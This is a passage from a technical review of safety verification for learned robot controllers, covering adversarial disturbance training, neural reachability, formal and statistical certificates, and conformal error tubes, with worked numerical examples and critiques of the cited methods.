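Hsu and colleagues prove that if the starting state passes the check, the robot stays safe for at least H + 1 steps. The count restarts each time a later check passes. The proof assumes that the dynamics model is accurate apart from the disturbance, that the robot's state is read accurately, that the disturbance stays within its bound, and that the regions fully cover the approximation error. It doesn't assume that the networks are accurate, so the discounting error in the learned value can't invalidate it.

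This guarantee is weaker than persistent safety because an unavoidable violation may come after the last simulated step. To extend the guarantee indefinitely, the check must also require the whole region to enter a terminal set within the horizon, as in SafeMPC, and an engineer still has to find that set.

### How often the learned opponent misses the worst case

The experiments used a simulated car with five state dimensions, few enough that the problem could also be solved on a grid of about 91 million cells. The car had to avoid obstacles, stay on a straight road and not turn sideways. Hsu and colleagues could measure each network's errors separately by comparing it with the grid solution.

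The learned value wrongly classed states as safe at a rate of 1.4% and as unsafe at a rate of 20.4%. Against the grid's worst-case disturbance, the backup policy failed from 10.4% of the states that were truly safe. Simulations with the learned disturbance instead predicted safety in 12% of the states where the backup policy could in fact fail, because the learned disturbance missed an attack that would have caused failure.

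An opponent that misses the worst attack has the same effect as a disturbance bound that is too small. Suppose an engineer correctly allows for a braking loss of up to 2 m/s², but the opponent learns to cause a loss of only 1.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the certificate then requires a gap of 30.8 m instead of 33.3 m, so it wrongly certifies gaps between those two values as safe.

Hsu and colleagues also compared several safety filters against the grid's worst-case disturbance. The task policy alone would have violated a constraint from all 395 starting states.

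| Filter | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| Sign of the learned value | 94% |
| Simulated match against the learned opponent | 99% |
| Learned value with a safety margin of 0.05 | 100% |
| Check against all disturbances, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

The simulated match intervened about as rarely as the grid-based filter. The check against all disturbances intervened more often, at about the same rate as the learned value with a margin. That margin must be tuned by hand and comes with no guarantee.

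The test favoured all four filters, because the researchers chose only starting states from which the backup policy could survive the worst case. The perfect score also doesn't fully confirm the theorem, which applies only if the 5% that the researchers added to the disturbance bound is enough to cover the error of the linear approximation.

Even with better training, the disturbance policy may miss stronger attacks. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related training method converges locally to an equilibrium of the game. At a local equilibrium, small changes to the disturbance policy don't make it stronger, but a very different attack still might. For example, the policy may learn the best way to push a robot to the left but never learn that pushing it to the right would knock it over.

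### Simulated matches for legged robots

The check against all disturbances becomes very cautious when the regions grow quickly, so *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) returned to the simulated match. It applied the match to four-legged robots, using a model with 36 state dimensions and 12 control inputs. Earlier filters for legged robots used simplified models that were valid only for a limited range of motion, such as near a stable walking gait, and could fail when a push or uneven ground took the robot outside that range.

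The robot plays a reach-avoid game in which it must reach a stable stance within a fixed number of steps without falling, while the opponent applies disturbances to make it fall. The stance is the terminal set, so winning the game establishes lasting safety only if another policy can hold the stance against every permitted disturbance.

Both policies train in a standard physics simulator using the manufacturer's model of the robot. During operation, the filter simulates the proposed action, then plays the two policies against each other, and rejects the action if the robot loses. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a strategy that beats the strongest opponent also beats every other opponent, so one simulated trajectory is enough. Simulating only one trajectory keeps the calculation fast enough to use the full 36-dimensional model.

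The reasoning is correct for a true worst-case opponent, but the filter uses a learned one. On the five-dimensional car, a learned opponent missed some winning attacks, and in 36 dimensions there is no grid solution to measure how many the opponent misses. The filter therefore has no formal guarantee like that of the ISAACS check.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on two physical quadruped robots with different physical parameters and sensors. They report that it protected the robots better than the alternatives did against tugging and terrain missing from the model, without further training on the real robots. These trials are evidence that the filter can handle disturbances outside the simulator, but they don't test the worst case, because a person tugging on a robot is unlikely to find the most damaging sequence of forces.

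### Working backward through time

Training two opponents at once is also unstable, because the value network learns from both policies while they learn from it, so the targets for each keep changing. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies adversarial reinforcement learning to barrier functions. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a more stable way to solve the game.

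The 2023 method uses a finite horizon, so the value at the last step is known to be exactly h. Training starts there and works backward, like the sweeps in the toy car example. The method divides the horizon into windows, each with its own networks. After training one window, it freezes that window's networks and uses their values as the starting point for the window before it. The equation needs no discount, so it avoids the error that discounting causes in the 2019 method, but the result applies only up to the horizon.

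The two policy networks learn by imitating choices that the algorithm computes, rather than by playing against each other. The method assumes that actions and disturbances enter the dynamics linearly, so in continuous time the best choice for either side is at one end of its permitted range, such as full braking or the strongest gust. The algorithm takes each control and each disturbance in turn, simulates a step at both limits, compares the values of the two resulting states and uses the better choice as the training target.

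This takes two evaluations per control or disturbance. A system with 79 controls needs 158, whereas testing every combination of limits would need about 6 × 10²³. Earlier neural solvers for the continuous-time equation needed an accurate gradient of V, which is hard to learn near kinks in V. Comparing values removes the need for a gradient, which is why the title includes "gradient-free".

With discrete time steps, the best action or disturbance may lie between its limits. Feng and colleagues prove that when there is no opponent, restricting the agent to extreme actions makes an exact solution more cautious. Restricting the disturbance to extremes can make the solution less cautious. For example, a full gust might carry a drone past a thin pole that a weaker gust would push it into. The algorithm also chooses the disturbance without first seeing the agent's action, so the opponent loses its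 usual advantage. Both problems shrink as the time steps get shorter.

The largest tests had 40 and 80 dimensions and a special structure that allowed an exact solution. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions of success and failure.

| Method | Wrong success, 40-D | Wrong failure, 40-D | Wrong success, 80-D | Wrong failure, 80-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAACS | 23.3 | 76.2 | 25.6 | 78.7 |
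| DeepReachMPC | 2.6 | 0.001 | 2.1 | 0.000 |
| Feng and colleagues | 2.3 | 0.03 | 2.1 | 0.005 |

The new method was about as accurate as DeepReachMPC, a neural solver for the continuous-time equation, and ISAACS did far worse. In a 13-dimensional quadrotor test, the new policy succeeded from 4.8% of random starting states and the ISAACS policy never succeeded. Failure was already unavoidable from most of the starting states. These comparisons show that the new method trains more reliably on these tasks, but they don't show that it produces a stronger opponent, because none of the tests included a disturbance.

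Training backward in windows accounts for much of the improvement. In another test without a disturbance, a 10-dimensional task in which two cars have to pass each other on a narrow road, the policy succeeded in 99.7% of runs with this training and in 9.3% with a single network for the whole horizon.

Two further simulations included an opposing agent. In the first, a car had to avoid a person who could turn faster. Out of 20,000 runs, the new method wrongly predicted safety in 206. A grid solver did so in 1,569 because its solution contained numerical errors. But the runs used policies derived from the value function under test. If the opponent's policy is weak, an unsafe state can be predicted safe and also look safe in the run, so the error isn't counted.

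The second simulation, with 10 dimensions, shows more clearly how much the results depend on the opponent. Two pursuers had to catch an evader, which acted as the disturbance. The learned pursuers caught an evader controlled by a conventional planner in 88% of trials but caught the learned evader in only 42%. Testing against the weaker evader alone would have made the pursuers look about twice as successful, and a better evader than the learned one might escape more often.

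### Choosing how strong the opponent may be

Even a perfect opponent can use only the disturbances that the designer permits. Nguyen and colleagues treat this limit as part of the robot's operational design domain, the conditions under which it must work safely. The limit can cover wind, friction, manufacturing differences and errors in the model. The table shows the effect of different limits on a car at 20 m/s whose brakes are 2 m/s² weaker than the model predicts.

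| Permitted braking loss | Required gap | Unsafe gaps certified | Safe gaps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 25 m | 25 to 33.3 m | none |
| 1 m/s² | 28.6 m | 28.6 to 33.3 m | none |
| 2 m/s² | 33.3 m | none | none |
| 3 m/s² | 40 m | none | 33.3 to 40 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | none | 33.3 to 50 m |

A larger limit can also make up for a weak opponent. If the opponent achieves only three quarters of the permitted loss, a limit of 2.7 m/s² gives roughly the right gap. But the engineer would have to know how weak the opponent is, which is hard to measure without an exact solution.

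In the ISAACS experiments, backup policies became more robust as the disturbance limit used in training increased. The policy trained with the highest limit came close to the grid solution. Policies trained without disturbances, or with random ones, lost safety quickly as the test disturbances grew. Random disturbances mostly prepare a policy for average conditions, because a long run of harmful ones is rare.

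Feng and colleagues make the limit an input to the networks, so an engineer can set it after training. They tested this on a simulated race car that receives a 128-by-128-pixel image of the track. The opponent could push the car sideways and interfere with its steering and acceleration.

With the disturbance scale at 0.1 (range 0 to 0.3), the filtered car had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds on either familiar or new tracks. Without the filter, it collided in 56% of trials on familiar tracks and 48% on new ones. The filtered car averaged more than 9 m/s, with a top speed of 10 m/s, so the filter reduced its speed only slightly at this setting.

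For a small physical car, the researchers raised the scale to 0.2 to allow for delays and differences between the car and the model. With the filter, the car completed 10 laps of a new track without a collision. Without it, the car collided three times on its first lap. The car's top speed was 1.5 m/s, and the training model ignores tyre slip up to that speed. The laps therefore tested how well the filter tolerates delays and modelling errors at low speed, but not whether it can control a skid.

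## Checking a learned safe set after training, 2021 to 2026

Ten laps without a collision give evidence only about the states the car passed through. A learned certificate covers every state it accepts, and a low training error doesn't establish that all of them are safe. For example, a car braking from 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop. If the gap is 24.5 m, the true safety value V is +0.5, which means the car will crash. A network output that is too low by 0.6 gives −0.1, so the certificate accepts the state as safe. At a gap of 100 m, the same error changes nothing. Small errors change a state's classification only near V = 0, so the average error over all states can be tiny while the network falsely certifies a strip along the boundary.

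### DeepReach and its training error

Bansal and Tomlin (2021), in *DeepReach*, introduced a typical example of a certificate that needs checking. DeepReach trains a network directly on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, whereas Q-learning uses observed transitions. The network takes a state and a time and outputs V(s,t). In the convention used here, the training error at a sampled point is

|V(s,T) − h(s)| + λ·|max{h(s) − V(s,t), ∂V/∂t + min over a of max over d of ∇V · f(s,a,d)}|,

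where λ is a weight and the first term applies only at the final time T. Without that term the network could learn a useless answer, since any constant at or above the highest value of h satisfies the equation.

The second term contains the gradient of V, so the network has to learn both the values and the slopes of V accurately. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability* (2024) explains that such networks represent gradients poorly, which is why DeepReach uses sine functions instead. Training begins at the final time, where h gives the value of V, and gradually extends to earlier times.

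The computation needed for training depends on how complicated V is, not on the number of grid cells, but *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) describes accurate value functions as hard to obtain in high dimensions. If the training error were zero everywhere, the network would equal the true safety value. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) adapts convergence results for similar equation solvers to DeepReach, but real training stops at some error above zero. The engineer knows the error at the sampled points but not the largest error or where it occurs.

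### Proving a limit on the error

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, convert the training error into a safety margin. Suppose the error at the final time is at most ε₁ for every state, and the error in the equation is at most ε₂ for every state and time. The network's value then differs from the true one by at most

ε₁ + ε₂·(T − t).

With ε₁ = 0.015, ε₂ = 0.285 and a horizon of 1, the difference is at most 0.3. Every state with a network value of −0.3 or lower is therefore safe over that horizon. With the same errors and a horizon of 10, the margin would have to be about 2.9.

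Sampling can't prove such limits, so Solanki and colleagues use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a logical formula. Here it searches for a counterexample, a state and time where the error exceeds the limit. The solver bounds the error over whole boxes of states and splits any box it can't decide. It can return a false counterexample, but if it rules out every box, that proves none exists. After a counterexample, training resumes with 10% of the samples drawn near it.

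They tested the method on the two-dimensional double integrator, with a network of 16 neurons and a horizon of 1. The solver proved a margin of 0.3 in 23 minutes, then found a counterexample to 0.27 in 22 seconds. After more training, the solver proved 0.27 in 46 minutes and 0.243 in 92 minutes, but training then failed to reach the next target, 0.219.

A margin of 0.243 is large for this problem, which starts from the disc x² + v² ≤ 0.5. Raising that limit by 0.243 would increase the radius from 0.71 to 0.86. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the solver restricts the method to small networks.

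### Checking one step from every state

The certified set can be safe even if the network's values are inaccurate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, therefore verify two properties of the set for a fixed backup policy:

1. Every state with V(s) ≤ 0 satisfies the constraint.
2. From every such state, the policy's action leads to another state with V ≤ 0.

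As with any viability domain, these two properties guarantee safety forever. The toy car from the hand-worked example needs gaps of at least 0, 1, 3 and 6 at speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table checks both properties for three possible learned sets, with full braking as the policy.

| Learned minimum gaps | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 5 | fails | speed 3 with gap 5 leads to speed 2 with gap 2, outside the set |
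| 0, 1, 4, 7 | passes | every state leads to another in the set |
| 0, 2, 3, 6 | fails | speed 2 with gap 3 leads to speed 1 with gap 1, outside the set |

The last set fails even though every state in it is safe. It excludes a safe state that the car has to pass through, so the one-step argument does not hold.

Yang and colleagues use ReLU networks because each unit is either on or off, and the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed. The check then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. The solver fixes a few units, bounds the outputs that remain possible and discards the case if it can't contain a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the case by fixing another unit.

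The value network has 64 hidden ReLUs. For tasks with nonlinear dynamics, checking the second property involves two copies of that network and a dynamics network of the same size, which gives up to 2^192 activation patterns. The bounds eliminate most of these patterns, and Yang and colleagues also train the networks to have fewer linear pieces. One check of a small network in four dimensions could otherwise take more than two hours.

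Each solver run finds only one counterexample, so the algorithm first removes most of them with a faster gradient-based search. Retraining on counterexamples tends to shrink the certified set, sometimes until nothing remains. To counter this, the algorithm also looks for states just outside the set that satisfy the constraint and enter the set in one step. Adding such states to a valid set keeps the set valid, so training lowers their values to include them.

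The method produced a verified set on all nine simulated tasks. The table shows five of them, with times on a desktop computer. The last column gives the share of the policy's safe states that the certificate accepts, estimated from 100-step simulations.

| Task | Dimensions | Search and retraining | Final proof | Safe states accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
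| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 12 s | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 83 s | 172 s | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

Run time depends on the system's dynamics and the number of solver runs, as well as on dimension. The robot arm has linear dynamics, so its final proof was quick, but the solver had to run 15 times before it found no counterexample.

For the robot dog, an earlier, unverified network falsely certified a state as safe. It gave the state a negative value, but the dog went on to violate its constraint, and the value turned positive only partway along the trajectory. The verified network's value was positive throughout the same trajectory.

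The solver requires piecewise linear functions, so Yang and colleagues replaced nonlinear dynamics and constraints with fitted neural networks. The proof for the robot dog therefore applies to a small network trained on recordings of the robot's motion. They acknowledge that this network doesn't match the real robot and treat the network as the system under test.

### Following a ball of states

A proof for a whole region becomes expensive quickly as dimensions are added. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, reach 12 dimensions by checking a small ball of states at a time. They consider reach-avoid problems, in which l is at or below zero inside the target. Without a disturbance, and in the signs used here, their value satisfies

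V(s) = max{h(s), min{l(s), γ·min over a of V(s′)}}.

Discounting only the future value keeps the correct sign for states that can succeed. It also limits how fast V can change between nearby states if γ·L is below 1, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. For example, if the distance between two states can grow by up to 5% per step, γ must be below 0.952.

Li and colleagues found that training converged faster under this condition, but a very low γ makes the sign unreliable for states that reach the target late. They chose γ = 0.95.

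Smoothness helps the network learn V, but the check itself doesn't rely on the network's value. It simulates the learned policy from one state without disturbances and records the actions. It then asks where the same actions could lead from any starting state within a distance ε_s, if the disturbance has size at most ε_d at each step. After t steps, the true state lies within

r_t = L^t·ε_s + L_d·ε_d·(1 + L + … + L^(t−1))

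of the simulated one, where L_d limits the effect of the disturbance. If h can change by at most L_h per unit of distance, then h is at most h(simulated state) + L_h·r_t. The method certifies the ball if this bound stays below zero until the robot reaches the target and a similar bound on l confirms that it gets there.

The radius r_t grows exponentially. The table starts from a ball of radius 0.1 and lets the disturbance add 0.01 per step.

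| Largest growth per step | Radius after 15 steps | Radius after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.42 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 3.39 |

If L_h is 1 and the simulated value of h is −0.5 at step 15, the bound confirms safety there with 5% growth but not with 10%. A slower version of the check uses second-order cone programming, a type of convex optimisation. It replaces the ball with a tighter set of possible states and finds the worst constraint value in that set directly.

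In the 12-dimensional test, a drone had to overtake another and fly through a gate before it. The other drone's acceleration was uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s². In the 10-dimensional test, a car on a simulated highway overtook another despite oncoming traffic. The horizons were 15 and 30 steps. Both versions of the check ran about 10 times a second with balls of radius 0.1.

In simulations with random disturbances, the learned policy succeeded from 88.9% of states in the learned set for the drone race and 99.2% for the highway. It always succeeded from states certified by cone programming. On real drones, it succeeded from all 50 certified starts, after the researchers excluded a few crashes caused by low batteries or motion-tracking failures.

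Certifying a large region this way is impractical in 12 dimensions. Covering a region one unit wide in each dimension would take at least 750 billion balls of radius 0.1. At a tenth of a second per ball, the checks would take more than 2,000 years. The method is therefore more useful for checking the robot's current surroundings as it moves.

Like other reach-avoid certificates, this one guarantees safety only until the robot reaches the target. The target here is to be ahead of another drone and flying faster, which does not by itself keep the robot safe afterwards.

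### Counting failures in random simulations

An engineer can check a certified set without Lipschitz constants or solvers by drawing random states from it and simulating the backup policy from each. If the policy fails from a share p of the states, the probability of seeing no failure in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, which is 0.001 for p = 0.001 and N = 6,905. If all 6,905 trials succeed, the engineer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

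| Failure rate to rule out | Trials for 99.9% confidence | Trials for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 132 |
| 1% | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| one in a million | 6.9 million | 13.8 million |

Showing that the failure rate is lower takes many more samples, while raising the confidence level takes only a few more. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so it applies equally to a car and a humanoid robot. By the same calculation, 50 randomly chosen drone flights without a crash would rule out only failure rates above about 13% at 99.9% confidence.

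The 0.1% is a share of the states the engineer samples from, so it does not certify any single state. Suppose the engineer samples speeds from 0 to 40 m/s and gaps from 0 to 200 m, and tests only the states that the certificate accepts. The network is correct except at speeds between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s, where it accepts gaps up to 1 m too short. These falsely certified states make up about 0.015% of the certified set, so 6,905 trials have a 36% chance of missing them all. The engineer's conclusion would still be correct, since 0.015% is below 0.1%.

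Now suppose the car always approaches the wall at 20 m/s, and the least restrictive filter lets it continue until V reaches zero. The car enters the faulty strip and crashes on every approach. A safety filter makes such visits likely because it lets a reward-seeking policy go right up to the boundary, where the network's errors matter most.

### Choosing the margin from the same simulations

The arithmetic above assumes that the engineer fixes the certified set before testing it. If some trials fail and the engineer shrinks the set to exclude them, the remaining trials no longer count as an independent test. Scenario optimisation allows for this. It chooses the tightest margin that fits all N samples, then limits the chance that a new sample will violate it. For a risk ε, confidence 1 − β and d adjustable quantities, a sufficient number of samples is

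N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d).

Conformal prediction reaches a similar result by ranking. Suppose the engineer simulates the policy from 999 random states and records how far the worst constraint value exceeds the network's prediction, V, each time. A new state drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that its excess is larger than all the others is at most 0.1%. If the largest recorded excess is 0.4, the engineer can certify only the states with V ≤ −0.4.

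This needs far fewer than 6,905 simulations because the 0.1% failure rate is an average over possible sets of 999 samples, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. Here the ranking bounds only the certificate's errors, though it can also bound those of a learned dynamics model.

In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) apply scenario optimisation to the 12-dimensional drone race. They simulate pairs of nearby starting states under the same actions and record the largest separation at each step. These measured separations replace the radius r_t in Li and colleagues' formula, which makes the check less cautious. They use 158 pairs, the number the scenario formula gives for ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and d = 1.

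The theorem gives 99.9% confidence that at most 10% of sampled states are both certified and unsafe. This is a weaker guarantee than a 10% limit on the failure rate among certified states. If the method certifies a fifth of the samples, half of the certified states could be unsafe without exceeding the limit.

The proof also bounds each step's separation individually, although a certified run depends on all of its steps. An engineer could cover a 30-step run by treating the 30 separations as adjustable quantities, but the formula would then require about 740 pairs.

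The first certified set is conservative, so the drone tries to extend it during flight. The algorithm places a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulates the policy from 158 random states in the ball. If any simulation fails, the algorithm shrinks the ball to exclude the nearest failure and draws 158 new states. It accepts the ball once a batch has no failures.

Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work, but adding up the risks from each round gives a simple one. If each round has at most a 0.1% chance of passing a ball with too many failures, the chance of this happening at least once in ten rounds is at most 1%.

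Random samples can leave much of such a ball untested. If the algorithm samples a 12-dimensional ball uniformly, only about one sample in 4,000 falls within half the radius of the centre. The limit on the overall failure rate still holds, but a batch of 158 samples will usually contain no states from that inner region.

The drone follows the learned policy inside a certified region. Elsewhere, a planner steers it towards the nearest certified region. In 500 simulated starts, this combination succeeded more often than the learned policy alone or any of the planning methods it was compared with. In a separate timing test, the planner was active in 38% of steps. The full calculation averaged 126 milliseconds per step, longer than the 100-millisecond control interval. The method has not yet been flown on a real drone.

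Smith and colleagues state that their probabilities apply to the sampled states, not to the states the drone meets in flight. They use the certificates to decide when to trust the learned policy. The higher success rate is evidence that this works, but it doesn't verify the 10% limit.

### What each check buys

The table compares the guarantees with the largest tests and their costs.

| Method | What it proves | Horizon | Dimensions | Cost |
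|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solanki and colleagues | the network's error is below a stated limit throughout a region | 1 time unit | 2 | 23 to 92 minutes per proof |
| Yang and colleagues | every certified state stays safe under the policy | unlimited | 6 | up to 14 minutes of retraining, then up to 5 minutes for the proof |
| Li and colleagues | every state in a ball reaches the target safely under any permitted disturbance | 15 to 30 steps | 12 | about 0.1 seconds per ball |
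| Smith and colleagues | with 99.9% confidence, at most 10% of sampled states are certified and unsafe | 30 steps | 12 | under 1 second in advance, then about 0.13 seconds per step |

Only Yang and colleagues' method establishes persistent safety by itself, and it does so for small networks and systems with up to six dimensions. An engineer with a larger system could combine methods, for example by proving that a small terminal set is safe forever and then using Li and colleagues' check to confirm that the system can reach it.

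### The model behind every check

All these methods test the certificate against equations, a fitted network or a simulator. If these assume dry-road braking, a formal proof would confirm that the car is safe 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and all 6,905 simulations would end without a crash, but the real car would hit the wall because the road is wet.

A disturbance set can cover model errors if the check considers every disturbance in the set. Solanki and colleagues' theory already takes the worst disturbance at each moment, although their double-integrator test included no disturbance. Li and colleagues include the disturbance limit ε_d in their formula. Yang and colleagues' method has no disturbance, but an engineer could strengthen its second property to require that the next state have V ≤ 0 for every permitted disturbance. The solver would then search over more variables, and the certified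 set would probably shrink.

Random simulation is poorly suited to testing worst-case disturbances. Suppose the simulator picks strong or weak brakes with equal probability at each of 25 braking steps. The chance of weak brakes at every step is about 3 in 100 million, so 6,905 runs will almost certainly not include that case. A trained opponent like the one in ISAACS would produce harsher tests, though it can also miss the worst case.

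The certificate also needs a margin for errors in the robot's estimate of its own state. If the car measures 20 m/s but may be travelling at 20.5 m/s, its stopping distance could be 1.3 m longer than it calculates. If the measured gap may also be 0.3 m too large, the certificate should accept only states with V ≤ −1.6. Li and colleagues' method allows for any estimation error up to ε_s because it certifies a whole ball of states, and the true state can be anywhere in that ball.

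The engineer still has to choose limits that cover the real errors. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the disturbance limit from earlier data or a physical model, and their check assumes that this estimate is correct. In the drone race, the limit covered the other drone's acceleration but not low batteries or lost tracking, which caused the crashes that Li and colleagues excluded. Checking whether a limit is large enough requires measuring how far the model's predictions are from what the real system does.

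## Statistical guarantees for learned dynamics, 2023 to 2026

Conformal prediction uses measured errors in a model's predictions to set a limit on the next error. It can supply a safety margin for a value network or be applied directly to the learned dynamics model. For the dynamics model, it replaces the smoothness limits of the Gaussian process methods with an assumption about where the data come from.

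### From past errors to a limit on the next one

The engineer trains the model on some of the recorded runs and holds back n others as a calibration set. On each of these, the engineer measures the distance between the prediction and what actually happened. Suppose the next run comes from the same source, so that the n + 1 runs could equally well have occurred in any order. Statisticians call such runs exchangeable. The next error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors. For a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − α, the engineer sorts the n errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

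p = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose the engineer makes 99 test stops from 20 m/s, 20 of them on wet roads, and the model always predicts the dry-road stopping distance of 25 m. With α = 0.1, p is 90. The wet stops produce the 20 largest errors, so the 90th smallest error, about 8.3 m, comes from a wet stop. Adding this to the prediction gives a limit of 33.3 m. The next stop will be within that limit with a probability of at least 90%, even though the model's prediction is only for dry roads. With fewer than nine test stops, p would be larger than n and there would be no finite limit.

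The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over the next stop. Coverage with any one calibration set varies around the target, and varies less as the set grows (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*). At a target of 90%, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration runs and about 1 point with 900.

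### Covering every step of a run

A car stays safe only if its real path stays within the limits at every step. The engineer ranks the model's prediction errors separately at each step, across all runs. Whole runs are exchangeable if they are independent and come from the same source. The errors within a run are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before, so the engineer can't simply pool them.

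The simplest way to combine the steps is a union bound, which adds up their failure probabilities. To cover T steps with probability 1 − α, the limit at each step has to hold with probability 1 − α/T. For 20 steps and 95% overall, that means 99.75% per step, which takes at least 399 calibration runs. These limits are usually wider than necessary, because a large error at one step tends to be followed by large errors at the next few, and the union bound counts each of them separately.

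Cleaveland and colleagues instead give each run a single score,

R = max(w₁·R₁, w₂·R₂, …, w_T·R_T),

where R_t is the error at step t and w_t is a weight. If C is the conformal limit on R, then with probability at least 1 − α the error is at most C/w_t at every step. The weights matter because errors usually grow over time. If the typical error rises from 0.1 m at the first step to 1 m at the last, equal weights would give a limit of a metre or more even for the first step. The method chooses the weights that minimise C on one part of the calibration data, then computes the final limit on the other part. Using the same runs for both would break exchangeability.

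In simulations of pedestrians over 20 steps, with a coverage target of 95%, the single score covered 95.6% of runs on average and the union bound 99.5%. For the altitude of a simulated fighter jet over 25 steps, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. The single score also gave smaller regions, especially for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the difference was larger there because very large errors were more common, and the union bound uses a much higher quantile of the errors.

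### ReCORS: an error tube around each predicted path

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use these limits to check a policy when the dynamics have to be learned. Their method, ReCORS, runs the policy in the learned model from a given start state. At each step, it takes all states within the conformal limit of the predicted state, and these regions together form an error tube. The start state passes the check if no state in the tube violates the constraint.

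The model predicts that the car, starting at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, will stop with 5 m to spare. This starting state would pass as safe under an error limit of 4 m at the end of the run. The 8.3 m limit from the test stops would reject it, which is correct for a wet road.

In the check by Li and colleagues, the radius grew exponentially. ReCORS measures the error after t steps directly, so the tube grows only as fast as the observed errors. The tube also covers randomness in the system, since the measured errors include it. When a constraint limits a single coordinate, such as height, the check only compares the edge of the tube with the limit. For more complicated constraints, Ma and colleagues point to existing verification programs for neural networks.

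A narrow tube requires a policy whose behaviour the model can predict, so ReCORS trains the two together. It first fits the model to runs with random actions. In each later round, it collects runs with the current policy and updates the model, giving more weight to the state variables that appear in the constraints. It then improves the policy using three objectives:

1. earn reward;
2. keep the tube narrow while covering the target share of transitions;
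3. keep the whole tube within the constraints from a fixed set of starts.

Ranking errors doesn't give a usable gradient, so during training a second network predicts the width of the tube. The horizon starts short and grows by one step when the policy passes the check, or after a set number of rounds. One term in the training objectives is meant to reward paths that become safer over time, but its printed formula has the opposite sign, probably by mistake. The guarantee doesn't depend on the training objectives or the width network, because the final check computes new limits from fresh runs of the finished policy.

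### Seven simulated settings

Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS in seven simulated settings. The dimensions below refer to the system's state, except in the last two rows, where they refer to the sensor readings.

| Setting | Dimensions | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | pole angle and cart position |
| Lane following | 3 | distance from the lane centre and heading |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | boundaries, tilt and fixed obstacles |
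| 3D quadrotor | 12 | boundaries, tilt and fixed obstacles |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | at least 0.5 m from the nearest obstacle |
| CarGoal | 72 | hazards and fragile objects |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | speed limit |

The baselines were the constrained methods RESPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O, PCPO and CRPO. For each policy, the researchers used 1,000 runs for calibration and 2,000 more to find the share of starting states that passed.

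On cart-pole, none of the baselines had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (1 second), while ReCORS guaranteed a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). ReCORS did better than most baselines in the other settings. In much longer simulations, which the guarantee doesn't cover, its policies rarely violated the constraints.

RESPO and CRPO matched ReCORS's verified horizons on the 2D and 3D quadrotors with fixed obstacles, but only because their drones had learned to stay roughly in place, earning almost no reward. RESPO did the same with moving obstacles. A drone that hardly moves is easy to predict and stays clear of fixed obstacles, so a verified horizon means little unless the reward is reported with it. A low verified probability can also mislead, because a safe policy fails the check if the model predicts it badly, and only ReCORS had trained its policy to be predictable.

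The single score was usually no better than the union bound, and on the 2D quadrotor it was worse. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the best weights often being nearly equal, which they treat as equivalent to a union bound. But even with equal weights, the union bound requires a higher probability at each step, so the similar results need another explanation.

### What a perfect score certifies

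Ma and colleagues combine two sources of uncertainty in one theorem. The tube may miss the real path, and the tested starts may not represent all the starts the policy will face. If a share x̂ of N random starts passes, the theorem puts the probability of staying safe over the whole horizon at no less than

(x̂ − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))·(1 − α)·(1 − δ).

The experiments used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the square root is 0.030. If every test start passes, the result is 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. Even with infinitely many test starts, the result could not exceed 85.5%.

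The factor 1 − δ does not belong here. The square-root term already allows for an unlucky sample of starts, and this allowance is large enough with 95% confidence. Multiplying by 0.95 does not remove the need to state that confidence, because an unlucky sample can still make the result too high.

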